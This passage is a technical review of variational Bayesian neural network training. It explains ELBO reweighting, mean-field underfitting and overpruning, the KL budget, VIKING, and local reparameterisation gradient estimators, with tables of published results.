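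Harvey and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective itself, at least for networks with far more weights than examples and a $q$ with a single variance shared by all the weights. They fine-tuned a 50-layer image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared two fitted distributions. The one with the higher ELBO had a test accuracy of 28.6 per cent, and the other had 87.3 per cent. The less accurate one still ranked higher across a range of prior variances, and also under a tighter bound on the evidence computed from 50 samples. To fix this, they multiply the expected log-likelihood by the ratio of weights to examples, and update $\tau^2$ with the formula above after every pass through the data.

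Updating $\tau$ exactly after every pass makes the prior move quickly, which Blundell and colleagues warned about, yet it works here once the data have more weight. This suggests that the balance of the objective was the main problem in this setting. But these networks started from pre-trained weights, so the prior had no poor initial weights to fit. The experiments therefore don't rule out the earlier explanation for networks trained from scratch.

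#### Results against a grid search

With a prior centred on the pre-trained weights and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the reweighted method took Harvey and colleagues 2.2 hours, against 88.5 hours for MAP training with a grid search. One run took about as long under either method. The reweighted method was faster because it needed 4 runs instead of 144, so a coarser grid would narrow the gap. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the same 50-layer network, with NLL in brackets.

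| Centre of the prior | Training images | MAP with grid search | Reweighted ELBO, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 67.7 (0.97) | 62.3 (2.76) |
| Zero | 50,000 | 97.0 (0.10) | 92.9 (0.28) |
| Pre-trained weights | 100 | 69.0 (0.94) | 69.9 (1.01) |
| Pre-trained weights | 50,000 | 97.3 (0.09) | 96.8 (0.12) |

The learned variance performs nearly as well as the grid search when the prior is centred on the pre-trained weights, but four to five percentage points worse when the prior is centred on zero. A plausible reason is that the zero-centred prior penalises the pre-trained weights themselves. The grid search can make this penalty very weak or remove it, but the formula always sets the variance to the average squared size of the weights.

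With the prior centred on zero, the learned variance also gives an NLL nearly three times as high as the grid search does. With the prior centred on the pre-trained weights, the gap is at most 0.07, but the learned variance still gives a higher NLL even with 100 images, where its accuracy is better. Similarly, when a language model was fine-tuned on 4,000 examples to classify news articles, the learned variance raised accuracy from 89.4 to 91.1 per cent but also raised the NLL from 0.03 to 0.08. The method is a fast way to set a prior for fine-tuning, but these figures give little reason to expect better probabilities from it than from a well-tuned MAP network.

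### Using the starting point as the prior

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, remove the KL term. They initialise $q$ to the prior and then minimise only the expected loss by stochastic gradient descent. A $q$ with no spread, concentrated on a single point with the lowest loss, would also minimise the expected loss. But a network with more weights than examples has many solutions, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts, which is here the prior.

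An example with two weights shows the mechanism. Let each weight have the prior $N(0,1)$, and let the only observation be a measurement $y$ of the first weight. Up to constants, the expected squared error is $(y - m_1)^2 + s_1^2$. Gradient descent moves $m_1$ to $y$ and $s_1$ to zero. The second weight does not appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The fitted $q$ therefore keeps the prior's uncertainty only where the data do not determine the weights.

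Wenger and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. Among all the Gaussians that minimise the expected loss, gradient descent finds the one closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single weight, the square of this distance is $(m - m_0)^2 + (s - s_0)^2$, where $m_0$ and $s_0$ are the prior's mean and standard deviation. This expression has no logarithm, so it stays finite when $s$ is zero, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. The result also holds with momentum, and they prove a similar one for classifying two separable classes. It extends the known result that ordinary gradient descent without a penalty finds the exact fit closest to the initial weights.

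The method still has a prior, whose centre and width are the initial mean and spread of $q$, and someone has to choose them. The optimiser is also part of the model, so changing it or the parameterisation can change the implied prior. In the linear theory, every network drawn from $q$ fits the training data exactly. If the measurements are noisy, the predictions therefore have no uncertainty at the training points, even though the fitted values include noise. ELBO training would keep some spread there. In the two-weight example with noise variance 1, the first weight would have a variance of 0.5.

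No theorem covers deep networks, so the evidence that the method works on them is experimental. Wenger and colleagues tested image classifiers on four datasets, with five random seeds each. Their method improved NLL over a standard network about as reliably as an ensemble of separately trained networks did, while ordinary ELBO training sometimes made it worse. On heavily corrupted images, their method had better NLL and ECE than the ensemble on every dataset. Only the input and output layers had learned distributions, which kept the extra memory to around 10 per cent. The results therefore do not show whether the starting point alone would regularise a network in which every weight had its own variance.

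## Choosing the approximating distribution and checking for underfitting

ELBO training finds the best $q$ within a chosen family of distributions, so the family limits how closely $q$ can match the posterior. MAP training involves no such choice. A larger family can match the posterior at least as well as any smaller family it contains, yet networks trained with larger families have sometimes made worse predictions. The usual problem is underfitting, in which $q$ stays so close to the prior that the network misses patterns in its training data.

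### Families and their sizes

The simplest family adds Gaussian noise of one fixed standard deviation to every weight, and training adjusts only the means. If training also adjusts the standard deviation, $q$ is an isotropic Gaussian, the family that Harvey and colleagues used for fine-tuning. A mean-field Gaussian gives every weight its own variance. A full covariance within each layer also captures correlations between that layer's weights. Structured families keep some correlations without storing all of them. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses one with only two variances, each covering a different set of directions in weight space.

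The table gives the sizes for a network with 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and one output, which has 751 weights including biases.

| Family | Numbers to train, for $d$ weights | Network with 751 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-variance noise | $d$ | 751 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | $d + 1$ | 752 |
| VIKING | $d + 2$ | 753 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | $2d$ | 1,502 |
| Full covariance within layers | $d$, plus $n(n+1)/2$ for each layer of $n$ weights | 247,427 |

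A full covariance matrix quickly becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. An image network with 272,378 weights is small by current standards, but its covariance matrix has 37 billion distinct entries and takes up 148 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

### Where a mean-field Gaussian misplaces variance

When the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field $q$ has the correct means. Its variance for each weight is the variance that weight would have if all the other weights were known. This is usually smaller than the weight's actual variance, which is why mean-field training is commonly thought to underestimate uncertainty. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the predictions can instead be too large.

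Suppose two weights each have prior variance 1, and we observe $w_1 + w_2$ nine times with noise variance 1. These observations give information about the sum but not the difference. The exact posterior variance of the sum is $2/19$, or 0.105, and that of the difference is still 2. The best mean-field $q$ gives each weight a variance of 0.1, so both the sum and the difference have variance 0.2. This is almost twice the correct variance for inputs like the training data, but only a tenth of it in the direction the data don't cover.

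The error grows with the number of weights. Suppose the prediction depends on 1,000 weights, with the inputs scaled so that its prior variance is still 2. The exact posterior variance stays at 0.105, but the mean-field variance rises to 1.96, which is almost the prior variance despite the nine observations.

Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact predictive variance. They also used IVON to train two neural networks, of widths 16 and 512, on a sine curve. Both networks' mean predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much broader uncertainty bands. The exact posterior for these networks is unknown, so the comparison only suggests that the linear result carries over.

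*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to symmetries. Many weight settings compute the same function, as do all settings with the same sum in the example. The posterior covers all of these settings, but a mean-field $q$ can cover only one region of them. The KL term therefore includes a penalty for covering only that region, even though the choice of region doesn't affect predictions.

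Swapping two hidden units is another such symmetry. With 50 hidden units, the penalty from swaps can reach $\ln 50!$, or 148 nats. If the units are tanh, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, and this can add another 35 nats. The penalty disappears when $q$ equals the prior, so it pulls the optimum towards the prior. The symmetries don't affect MAP predictions, because all the equivalent solutions give the same predictions.

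### The KL budget

The prior is itself a member of the usual families, so the best $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Rearranging that condition gives a limit on the KL term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(D \mid w)].$$

The right-hand side is the improvement in fit over networks drawn from the prior. It depends on the data and not directly on the number of weights, whereas the KL term is a sum over all the weights.

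Fadel and colleagues train a network with 272,378 weights on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Suppose this network classifies well only if every weight's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's. Even with all the means at zero, each weight then adds 1.81 nats to the KL term, for a total of about 492,000. A perfect classifier's log-likelihood on these labels is at most 115,000 nats higher than that of guessing all ten classes with equal probability. The ELBO is therefore much higher for guessing than for perfect classification with these variances.

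Training can easily reach the guessing solution. If the output layer has 650 weights, narrowing their distributions around zero to a hundredth of the prior's width adds about 2,700 nats to the KL divergence. All the other weights can stay at the prior, since they no longer affect the output.

A budget of 115,000 nats is enough to narrow 64,000 weights, or 23 per cent of the network, to a tenth of the prior's width. Spread evenly, it would narrow every weight to 0.44 of the prior's width. The limit is less restrictive for small networks with plenty of data. The 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST give a budget of 138,000 nats, and narrowing all the weights in a network of 44,426 to a tenth would take 80,000. These sums are only illustrative, because the number of nats needed depends on the ratio of $q$'s width to the prior's. A network that tolerates noisy weights needs less precision, and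 a narrower prior reduces the nats needed for a given precision but increases those needed for large means.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the balance on real networks. Like Hinton and van Camp, they read the negative ELBO as a code length, here the length of a message that sends the labels to a receiver who already has the images. Guessing the CIFAR-10 labels takes 166,000 bits (115,000 nats). Their best result with a Gaussian $q$ was 89,000 bits (62,000 nats), from a small convolutional network with test accuracy below 67 per cent.

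They then tried a code without $q$. The sender trains a network on the labels sent so far, uses its predictions to encode the next block, and repeats. The full code took 45,300 bits, and the final network had a test accuracy of 93.3 per cent. Networks can therefore compress these labels well, and the poor variational result is due to the approximation and its training.

The same pressure towards the prior can be useful because it can stop a network from memorising noise. When Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, which ordinary gradient descent can memorise, ELBO training left the KL term near zero and the network learned nothing.

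### Overpruning on small regression problems

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the families on six small regression datasets from the public UCI repository. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. They tuned the prior width for MAP training and all three variational families, and also tuned the noise level for the fixed-variance family. They averaged the results over 20 train-test splits.

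The table gives the average test log-likelihood in nats. This is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Early stopping means maximum likelihood training that ends before the network overfits. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself by simulating the motion of a particle. The HMC results come from an earlier paper that Turner co-wrote.

| Dataset (examples) | Early stopping | MAP | Fixed variance | Mean-field | Full covariance within layers | HMC |
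|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing (506) | −2.53 | −2.68 | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 | −2.27 |
| Concrete (1,030) | −3.55 | −4.29 | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 | −2.72 |
| Energy (768) | −0.62 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 | −0.93 |
| Power (9,568) | −2.78 | −2.78 | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 | −2.70 |
| Wine (1,588) | −1.55 | −1.01 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.91 |
| Yacht (308) | −0.95 | −1.14 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 | −1.62 |

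Mean-field training did better than MAP on five of the six datasets, but by a large margin only on Concrete. Fixed-variance noise did better than MAP on five and tied with it on Power. The full-covariance family did worse than MAP on four datasets and worse than mean-field on all six, with a gap of 1.26 nats on Yacht.

The full-covariance result is weak evidence against rich families, because training may not have reached the best $q$. Trippe and Turner trained the other two families with a technique that reduces gradient noise, but they could not use it for the full covariance. The comparison of mean-field with fixed variance is fairer. Fixed variance did better on four datasets, although only the 0.30-nat gap on Yacht is clearly larger than the sampling error. It also had an advantage, because Trippe and Turner chose its noise level using validation data but fitted the mean-field variances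 by maximizing the ELBO. The table therefore suggests that the ELBO can be a poor guide to how much noise the weights should have.

On Boston Housing, Trippe and Turner found that training had switched off 39 of the mean-field network's 50 hidden units. The posterior for each of these units' output weights was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors for their incoming weights had returned to the prior. They call this overpruning. The objective improved throughout training, but the NLL of the averaged predictions first fell and then rose on both the training and test data. The rise on the training data means that the network was fitting the data less well, whereas overfitting would typically raise the NLL only on the test data.

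Because of the KL term, switching off a hidden unit can raise the evidence lower bound. Each hidden unit in this network has 14 incoming weights, counting its bias, and one output weight. Keeping all 15 at a tenth of the prior's width adds 27 nats to the KL term. If the output weight is almost exactly zero, the incoming weights no longer affect the predictions, so they can return to the prior and add nothing to the KL term. Narrowing the output weight to a hundredth of the prior's width adds only 4 nats. Keeping the unit active therefore raises the bound only if it improves the fit by more than 23 nats. The output weight cannot also return to the prior, because multiplying the unit's random activation by a random weight would add noise to every prediction.

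MAP training applies much less pressure to remove units than ELBO training does. If the same 15 weights each lie half a prior standard deviation from zero, the MAP penalty is 1.9 nats. The ELBO penalty is the same 1.9 nats for the means plus 27 nats for the precision. If the variances are fixed, the precision part is constant and does not push training to remove a unit.

Trippe and Turner also tested whether poor optimisation was the cause. They generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior, and started training with the means at the true weights. Many units still switched off, though fewer did as the number of examples rose from 5 to 100. The sampled functions became a few steps, one for each tanh unit still active. With so little data, the posterior should be broad for most output weights, but $q$ was concentrated near zero for them.

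Some researchers welcome the effect as a way to compress networks. Trippe and Turner point out that Blundell and colleagues could delete 98 per cent of an MNIST network's weights while raising its error only from 1.24 to 1.39 per cent. Removing weights that do nothing saves memory, but a network that used those weights might have predicted better.

### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove what happens to a mean-field $q$ in the limit. As the hidden layers of a network grow wider with the dataset fixed, the predictions of the best $q$ converge to those of the prior. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth under these assumptions:

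- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and a more general version covers the sigmoid.
- The outputs have Gaussian noise of constant variance.
- The weights have standard Gaussian priors, and each layer divides its sums by the square root of its width, so that the prior over functions settles down as the network widens.
- The network has no output bias, or the bias serves only to fit the overall average.
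- $q$ is the global optimum of the ELBO.

In the same limit, the exact posterior's predictions still fit the data, so the failure comes from the approximation.

The proof begins with the KL budget, which has a ceiling that does not depend on the width $M$. That ceiling limits the total squared size of the means. For one hidden layer and $k$ inputs, the average prediction then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \;\le\; \frac23 \sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/k}{M}}\;\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

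which goes to zero as $M$ grows. A similar bound makes the variance return to its prior value. Both results remove any improvement in fit, so the KL term must go to zero as well.

The bound is too loose to be very useful for particular networks. Suppose there are 100 observations with an average square of 1, a prior predictive variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Under Kurle and colleagues' formula for the budget, the KL term can then be up to 1,000 nats. For an input with $\|x\|^2 = k$, the bound on the average prediction falls below 0.1 only at a width of 89 million. In practice, the collapse happens at much smaller widths. With two observations, at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found average predictions within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000.

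Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, obtain an explicit threshold for a simpler case, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They assume uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1. Unit $m$ has incoming weights $a_m$ with prior variance $1/k$ and an output weight $b_m$ with prior variance $1/M$, so the whole network computes $\beta \cdot x$ with $\beta = \sum_m b_m a_m$. Producing a given $\beta$ from the means adds at least $\sqrt{kM}\,\|\beta\|$ nats to the KL term. It improves the expected fit by at most $(N/\sigma^2)\|\hat\beta\|\|\beta\|$, where $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares solution. Every mean is therefore zero once

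$$M > \frac{N^2 \|\hat\beta\|^2}{k\,\sigma^4}.$$

With 100 examples, ten inputs, a noise variance of 1 and $\|\hat\beta\| = 1$, this happens above a width of 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the threshold rises to 100,000. Below the threshold, at most one hidden unit has nonzero means, which is an extreme form of overpruning.

MAP training under the same prior has the same threshold in this model, because its penalty on the weights obeys the same inequality. The posterior density then peaks at zero weights, although most of the posterior probability belongs to networks that fit the data. MAP training avoids this problem in practice because users choose the weight decay on validation data and do not normally strengthen it as the network widens. A wider prior helps ELBO training less, because it lowers the penalty on the means but raises the penalty on every weight that has to be precise.

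Practical networks fall outside the theorem in several ways, most importantly because they have too many training examples for their width. For $L$ hidden layers and $N$ examples, the proof requires the width to grow faster than $N^{L+1}$, so a network with one hidden layer and 50,000 examples would need a width well beyond 2.5 billion. Most image networks also use convolutions, several output classes and the ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and therefore not an odd function.

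The theorem can fail for ReLU networks because the average activation of a ReLU unit under the prior is positive and varies with the input. Giving each of the $M$ output weights a mean of $1/\sqrt{M}$ adds only half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, yet the resulting average prediction can follow data of the right shape, such as a dataset that Coker and colleagues construct. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that adding width without adding data makes mean-field underfitting more likely. The CIFAR-100 network that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON reached 75 per cent accuracy, so underfitting on that scale is not inevitable.

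### VIKING and directions that leave predictions alone

If underfitting occurs because the ELBO penalizes precision that has no effect on predictions, one remedy is to make $q$ precise only in the directions that the data constrain. In a network that computes $w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, doubling $w_2$ and halving $w_1$ leaves the output unchanged. Large networks have an enormous number of such directions in weight space, and most of them involve many weights at once, so a mean-field Gaussian cannot align with them.

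VIKING uses gradients to find the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training losses. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of each training example's loss with respect to the weights. A small step $u$ with $Ju = 0$ leaves every training loss unchanged, to first order. These steps form the kernel of $J$, and Fadel and colleagues call the directions at right angles to them the image. The approximating distribution $q$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$ in every kernel direction and $\sigma_{\text{im}}$ in every image direction. In the example with two weights, this family contains the exact posterior, which has variance 1 along the difference of the weights and $1/19$ along their sum.

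Fadel and colleagues tie the prior's standard deviation to $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$, so training sets both together. If $r$ is the number of image directions and $\rho = \sigma_{\text{im}}^2/\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$, the KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left[\, r\,(\rho - 1 - \ln \rho) + \frac{\|m\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2} \right],$$

where $m$ contains the means. The kernel directions add nothing of their own. With 50,000 training examples there are at most 50,000 image directions, however many weights the network has. Narrowing all of them to a tenth of the prior's width adds 90,000 nats, compared with 492,000 for narrowing every weight of the 272,378-weight network. The total now fits within the budget of 115,000, though with little left over for the means.

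To sample from $q$, VIKING draws a random vector and splits it into its kernel and image parts. It multiplies each part by that part's standard deviation and adds the results to the means. The split requires solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as there are examples. VIKING does this approximately with ten steps of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products with $J$ and never stores the full covariance. An ordinary training step needs one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient. VIKING needs about one per conjugate gradient step, or roughly ten per update when it draws one sample.

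Splitting a vector exactly would also take at least one pass through the whole dataset, and the kernel changes whenever the means do. VIKING therefore keeps its previous sample, mixes in fresh noise and removes the part that would affect the current minibatch. When Fadel and colleagues left out the fresh noise on FashionMNIST, training accuracy was highest but the network generalised worse. The samples are only approximately in the kernel, because a minibatch of 32 examples rules out at most 32 directions. The kernel is also a local description, so a long step along it can change the predictions.

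Fadel and colleagues report that the variances IVON learned on CIFAR-10 were nearly identical across the weights, which they take as a sign of an inaccurate approximation. Nearly identical variances would also follow from the mean-field family if the data gave each weight little information on its own, because every weight's variance would then be close to the prior's. In that case, learning a separate variance for each weight, which doubles the number of trained parameters, adds little over using a single shared variance. The observation comes from one dataset, so other networks may behave differently.

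VIKING had better accuracy and NLL than IVON on most of the image benchmarks. Odgers and colleagues suggest that avoiding inflated variance on familiar inputs may explain such gains, but nobody has tested this directly. Fadel and colleagues found that the KL term still often dominated training with the new family, and they multiplied it by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.0001 in their main image experiments.

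### Checks for underfitting

The ELBO alone is not enough to detect underfitting, because it can rise while the fit gets worse. The most direct check is to compute the NLL of averaged predictions on the training data regularly during training. If this NLL rises while the ELBO improves, as on Boston Housing, training is worsening the fit to reduce the KL term. The training NLL of a MAP network of the same size is a useful reference for how low the NLL can go, but it is too strict a standard if the MAP network has memorised the training data.

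Plotting the two parts of the ELBO separately can show the same thing earlier. In the fine-tuning run that ended with 28.6 per cent accuracy, Harvey and colleagues saw the KL term shrink towards zero while the expected log-likelihood did not visibly improve. For classification with the KL term at full weight, the negative ELBO can also be compared with a fixed threshold of $N \ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If it is above this threshold, the bound is worse than that of equal guessing.

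Comparing predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over the approximate posterior, both on the training data, helps to identify the cause of underfitting. If the mean weights fit well but the averaged predictions do not, the variances are too large, as in the linear examples of Odgers and colleagues. If neither fits, the means have moved back towards the prior, and reducing the variances after training will not correct them.

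Overpruning can be detected by counting inactive hidden units. A unit is inactive if the KL term summed over its incoming weights is near zero and its outgoing weights are narrowly concentrated around zero. The count is more informative when compared across widths. If doubling the width adds only inactive units, the extra capacity is unused. A wider network whose uncertainty also grows on the training inputs has the problem that Odgers and colleagues describe.

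The last check is to train the same network with fixed-variance noise and choose the noise level on validation data. This needs several runs, but each one trains only the means. If the fixed-variance network has a lower validation NLL than the mean-field one, learning the variances is making predictions worse, and the simpler family is the better choice for that problem.

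## Estimating the gradient and controlling its noise

A mean-field network can also predict badly because training never reached the best $q$. Gradient noise is a common reason, and ELBO training has more of it than MAP training. A MAP gradient is noisy only because each step uses a random minibatch, so computing it on the whole dataset removes the noise. An ELBO gradient is also noisy because the weights are drawn at random, and using the whole dataset doesn't remove that noise.

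### The reparameterised gradient

Take one weight with $q = N(m, s^2)$. Training needs the derivatives of the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)]$ with respect to $m$ and $s$. The difficulty is that $m$ and $s$ determine which weights come up, and do not appear in the loss itself. The usual solution is to write the weight as $w = m + s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a draw from a standard Gaussian. The average now runs over $\varepsilon$, whose distribution never changes, so we can differentiate inside it:

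$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[L'(m + s\varepsilon)], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s}\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\varepsilon\, L'(m + s\varepsilon)].$$

Each training step draws one $\varepsilon$ for each weight, computes the weights, and runs ordinary backpropagation. The resulting loss gradient is the estimate for $m$, and that gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon$ is the estimate for $s$. The KL term adds its own gradient, which is exact for a Gaussian prior. Both estimates are unbiased, or correct on average. Blundell and colleagues used them to remove the bias from Graves's method.

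The extra computation per pass is small. Unlu and Aitchison (2020), in *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, measured 43.2 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-10 with this estimator and 41.8 seconds for MAP training. Gradient noise slows ELBO training more than the extra computation does, because it requires smaller steps or more of them.

### Why the spread is harder to learn than the mean

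Suppose the loss is $L(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$, which has curvature 1, and that $m = 1$ and $s = 0.1$. The derivative of the loss is $w$ itself, so one draw gives these estimates:

$$\text{for } m:\; 1 + 0.1\varepsilon, \qquad \text{for } s:\; \varepsilon + 0.1\varepsilon^2.$$

The gradient estimate for the mean averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the estimate for the spread averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.01. Averaging $n$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so it takes about 100 draws to make the noise in the spread's gradient as small as the signal. For the mean, the signal is ten times the noise after one draw.

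An older method, the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, multiplies the loss by the derivative of $\log q$. It works even when the loss has no gradient, but here its gradient estimates would have a standard deviation of 5.3 for the mean and 8.1 for the spread. Reparameterisation became the standard choice because it is usually far less noisy, although its advantage has been proved only for quadratic losses.

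For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, the gradient estimate for the spread $s$ has mean $hs$ and variance $L'(m)^2 + 2h^2s^2$. The slope $L'(m)$ increases the variance without affecting the mean. Where the slope is zero, two draws would be enough. But minibatches reintroduce the slope's noise, because the slope on a minibatch is rarely zero even where the slope on the full dataset is.

The KL gradient, $s/\tau^2 - 1/s$, is free of noise, so the total gradient can be less noisy relative to its size than the loss part alone, but the noise can still be large. Let the loss above be the average over 99 examples, and let the prior variance be 1. The best spread is exactly $s = 0.1$, where the total loss gradient averages 9.9 and the KL gradient is −9.9. If $s$ starts at 0.05, the two gradients sum to −15 on average, which moves $s$ in the right direction, but the noise has a standard deviation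 of 99. Averaging about 44 draws would reduce that standard deviation to 15. At $s = 0.09$ the average sum is only −2.1, and the same relative accuracy takes about 2,200 draws, so the means can settle long before the variances do.

A less noisy formula for the same derivative, $s\,\mathbb{E}_q[L''(w)]$, uses the curvature of the loss instead of its slope. In the example the curvature is 1 everywhere, so every draw gives exactly 0.1. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Variational Inference with Price's Gradient Estimator*, studied this formula for Gaussians with a full covariance. For posteriors with a single well-behaved peak, they prove convergence with steps $d$ times as large as the existing theory allows for reparameterisation, where $d$ is the number of weights. In their experiments, the curvature-based gradient accounted for most of the faster convergence that researchers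 had attributed to the geometry used by a rival family of algorithms. Exact second derivatives take too much computation in a large network, so practical methods approximate them. IVON, for instance, builds a running estimate of the curvature from its sampled gradients.

### One draw for the whole batch

Most implementations draw one set of weights and use it for every example in the minibatch. This is fast because the whole batch goes through each layer as a single matrix multiplication. But all the examples then share the same error. If the draw makes one weight too large, that affects every gradient in the batch, and averaging the gradients cannot cancel the error.

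Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, make this precise. They analyse the estimated log-likelihood, but the same algebra holds for each component of the gradient. Let $g_i$ be the contribution of example $i$, and average over a batch of $B$ examples. The variance of the average contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, all divided by $B^2$:

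$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g) = \frac1B \mathrm{Var}(g_i) + \frac{B-1}{B}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_i, g_j).$$

The first part shrinks as the batch grows, while the second approaches the covariance. Drawing separate weights for each example makes the covariance zero. It is also zero in MAP training, which draws no weights.

Suppose example $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12(w - y_i)^2$, where the $y_i$ come from a very large dataset with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is then the earlier example's $\tfrac12 w^2$ plus a constant. The table gives the variance of the batch gradient at $m = 1$ and $s = 0.1$.

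| Batch size | MAP | Mean, shared draw | Mean, separate draws | Spread, shared draw | Spread, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0101 | 1.03 | 0.0202 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |

Sharing one draw across the batch does little harm to the gradient for the mean up to a batch size of about 100, but it makes large batches nearly useless for the spread. Increasing the batch size from one to 10,000 only halves the variance of the spread's gradient, whereas with separate draws the same increase reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

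But drawing separate weights for every example is slow. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so a batch of 1,000 examples would need a billion random numbers for that layer. The single matrix multiplication would also become 1,000 separate ones, which graphics processors run inefficiently. The next two methods get most or all of the benefit without storing separate weights.

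### Local reparameterisation

Kingma and colleagues' solution uses the fact that the weights into a unit affect the loss only through the weighted sum that the unit computes. If the weights are independent Gaussians, that sum is Gaussian too, so training can draw the sum directly. For a unit with inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, each example goes through these steps:

1. Compute the mean of the sum, $\gamma = \sum_i a_i m_i$, and its variance, $\delta = \sum_i a_i^2 s_i^2$.
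2. Draw one standard Gaussian number $\zeta$ and set the sum to $b = \gamma + \sqrt\delta\,\zeta$.
3. Apply the nonlinearity and repeat in the next layer.
4. Backpropagate through $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to get the gradients for every $m_i$ and $s_i$.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the weight means are 0.5 and −0.1, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The weighted sum then has mean 0.3 and variance $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, and sampling it directly takes one random number instead of two. In the layer with a million weights, this method takes 1,000 random numbers per example, and the whole batch requires two matrix multiplications, one for the means and one for the variances.

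Because each example gets its own $\zeta$, the covariance between examples is zero. The method is also less noisy than drawing separate weights for each example. With separate weights, the estimate for $s_i$ is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\, a_i \varepsilon_i$. Many combinations of $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ give the same $b$, so much of the randomness in $\varepsilon_i$ does not affect the loss. The local estimate replaces $\varepsilon_i$ with its average over all the combinations that give the same $b$, which is $a_i s_i \zeta / \sqrt\delta$.

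Statisticians call this averaging Rao–Blackwellisation, and it never increases the variance. *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients* (Lam, Bui and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for layers with independent weights. With 1,000 inputs of equal size and equal spreads, the random multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 1. Both methods give the same estimate for $m_i$, $\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\, a_i$, so the additional noise reduction is entirely in the estimates for the spreads, where the noise is worst.

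Kingma and colleagues measured the variances in a network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST with batches of 1,000. The size of each weight also sets its spread, so a weight's gradient includes its effect through the spread as well as its direct effect. The table gives the average variance after 10 and 100 passes through the data.

| Weight noise | Top layer, 10 passes | Top layer, 100 passes | Bottom layer, 10 passes | Bottom layer, 100 passes |
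|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| None | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Local reparameterisation has between a sixth and a third of the gradient variance of a shared draw. The last row, with no weight noise, is the closest to MAP training. The local method has at most three times the variance of that row after 10 passes, but 12 to 20 times after 100 passes. As the network learns to fit the examples, their gradients shrink, and so does the noise from the choice of minibatch. Most of the remaining variance therefore comes from the weight noise.

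One pass took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for every example. This is about 220 times faster, but few people would use the slower method. The comparison does not show how the trick affects training time relative to the usual shared draw.

The trick requires the weights to be independent Gaussians and each weight to enter only one sum per example. Convolutional layers break the second condition because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. This makes the sums at different positions correlated, so drawing them independently would change the model. Lam and colleagues extend the averaging to this case by solving a system of equations with the conjugate gradient method at each step.

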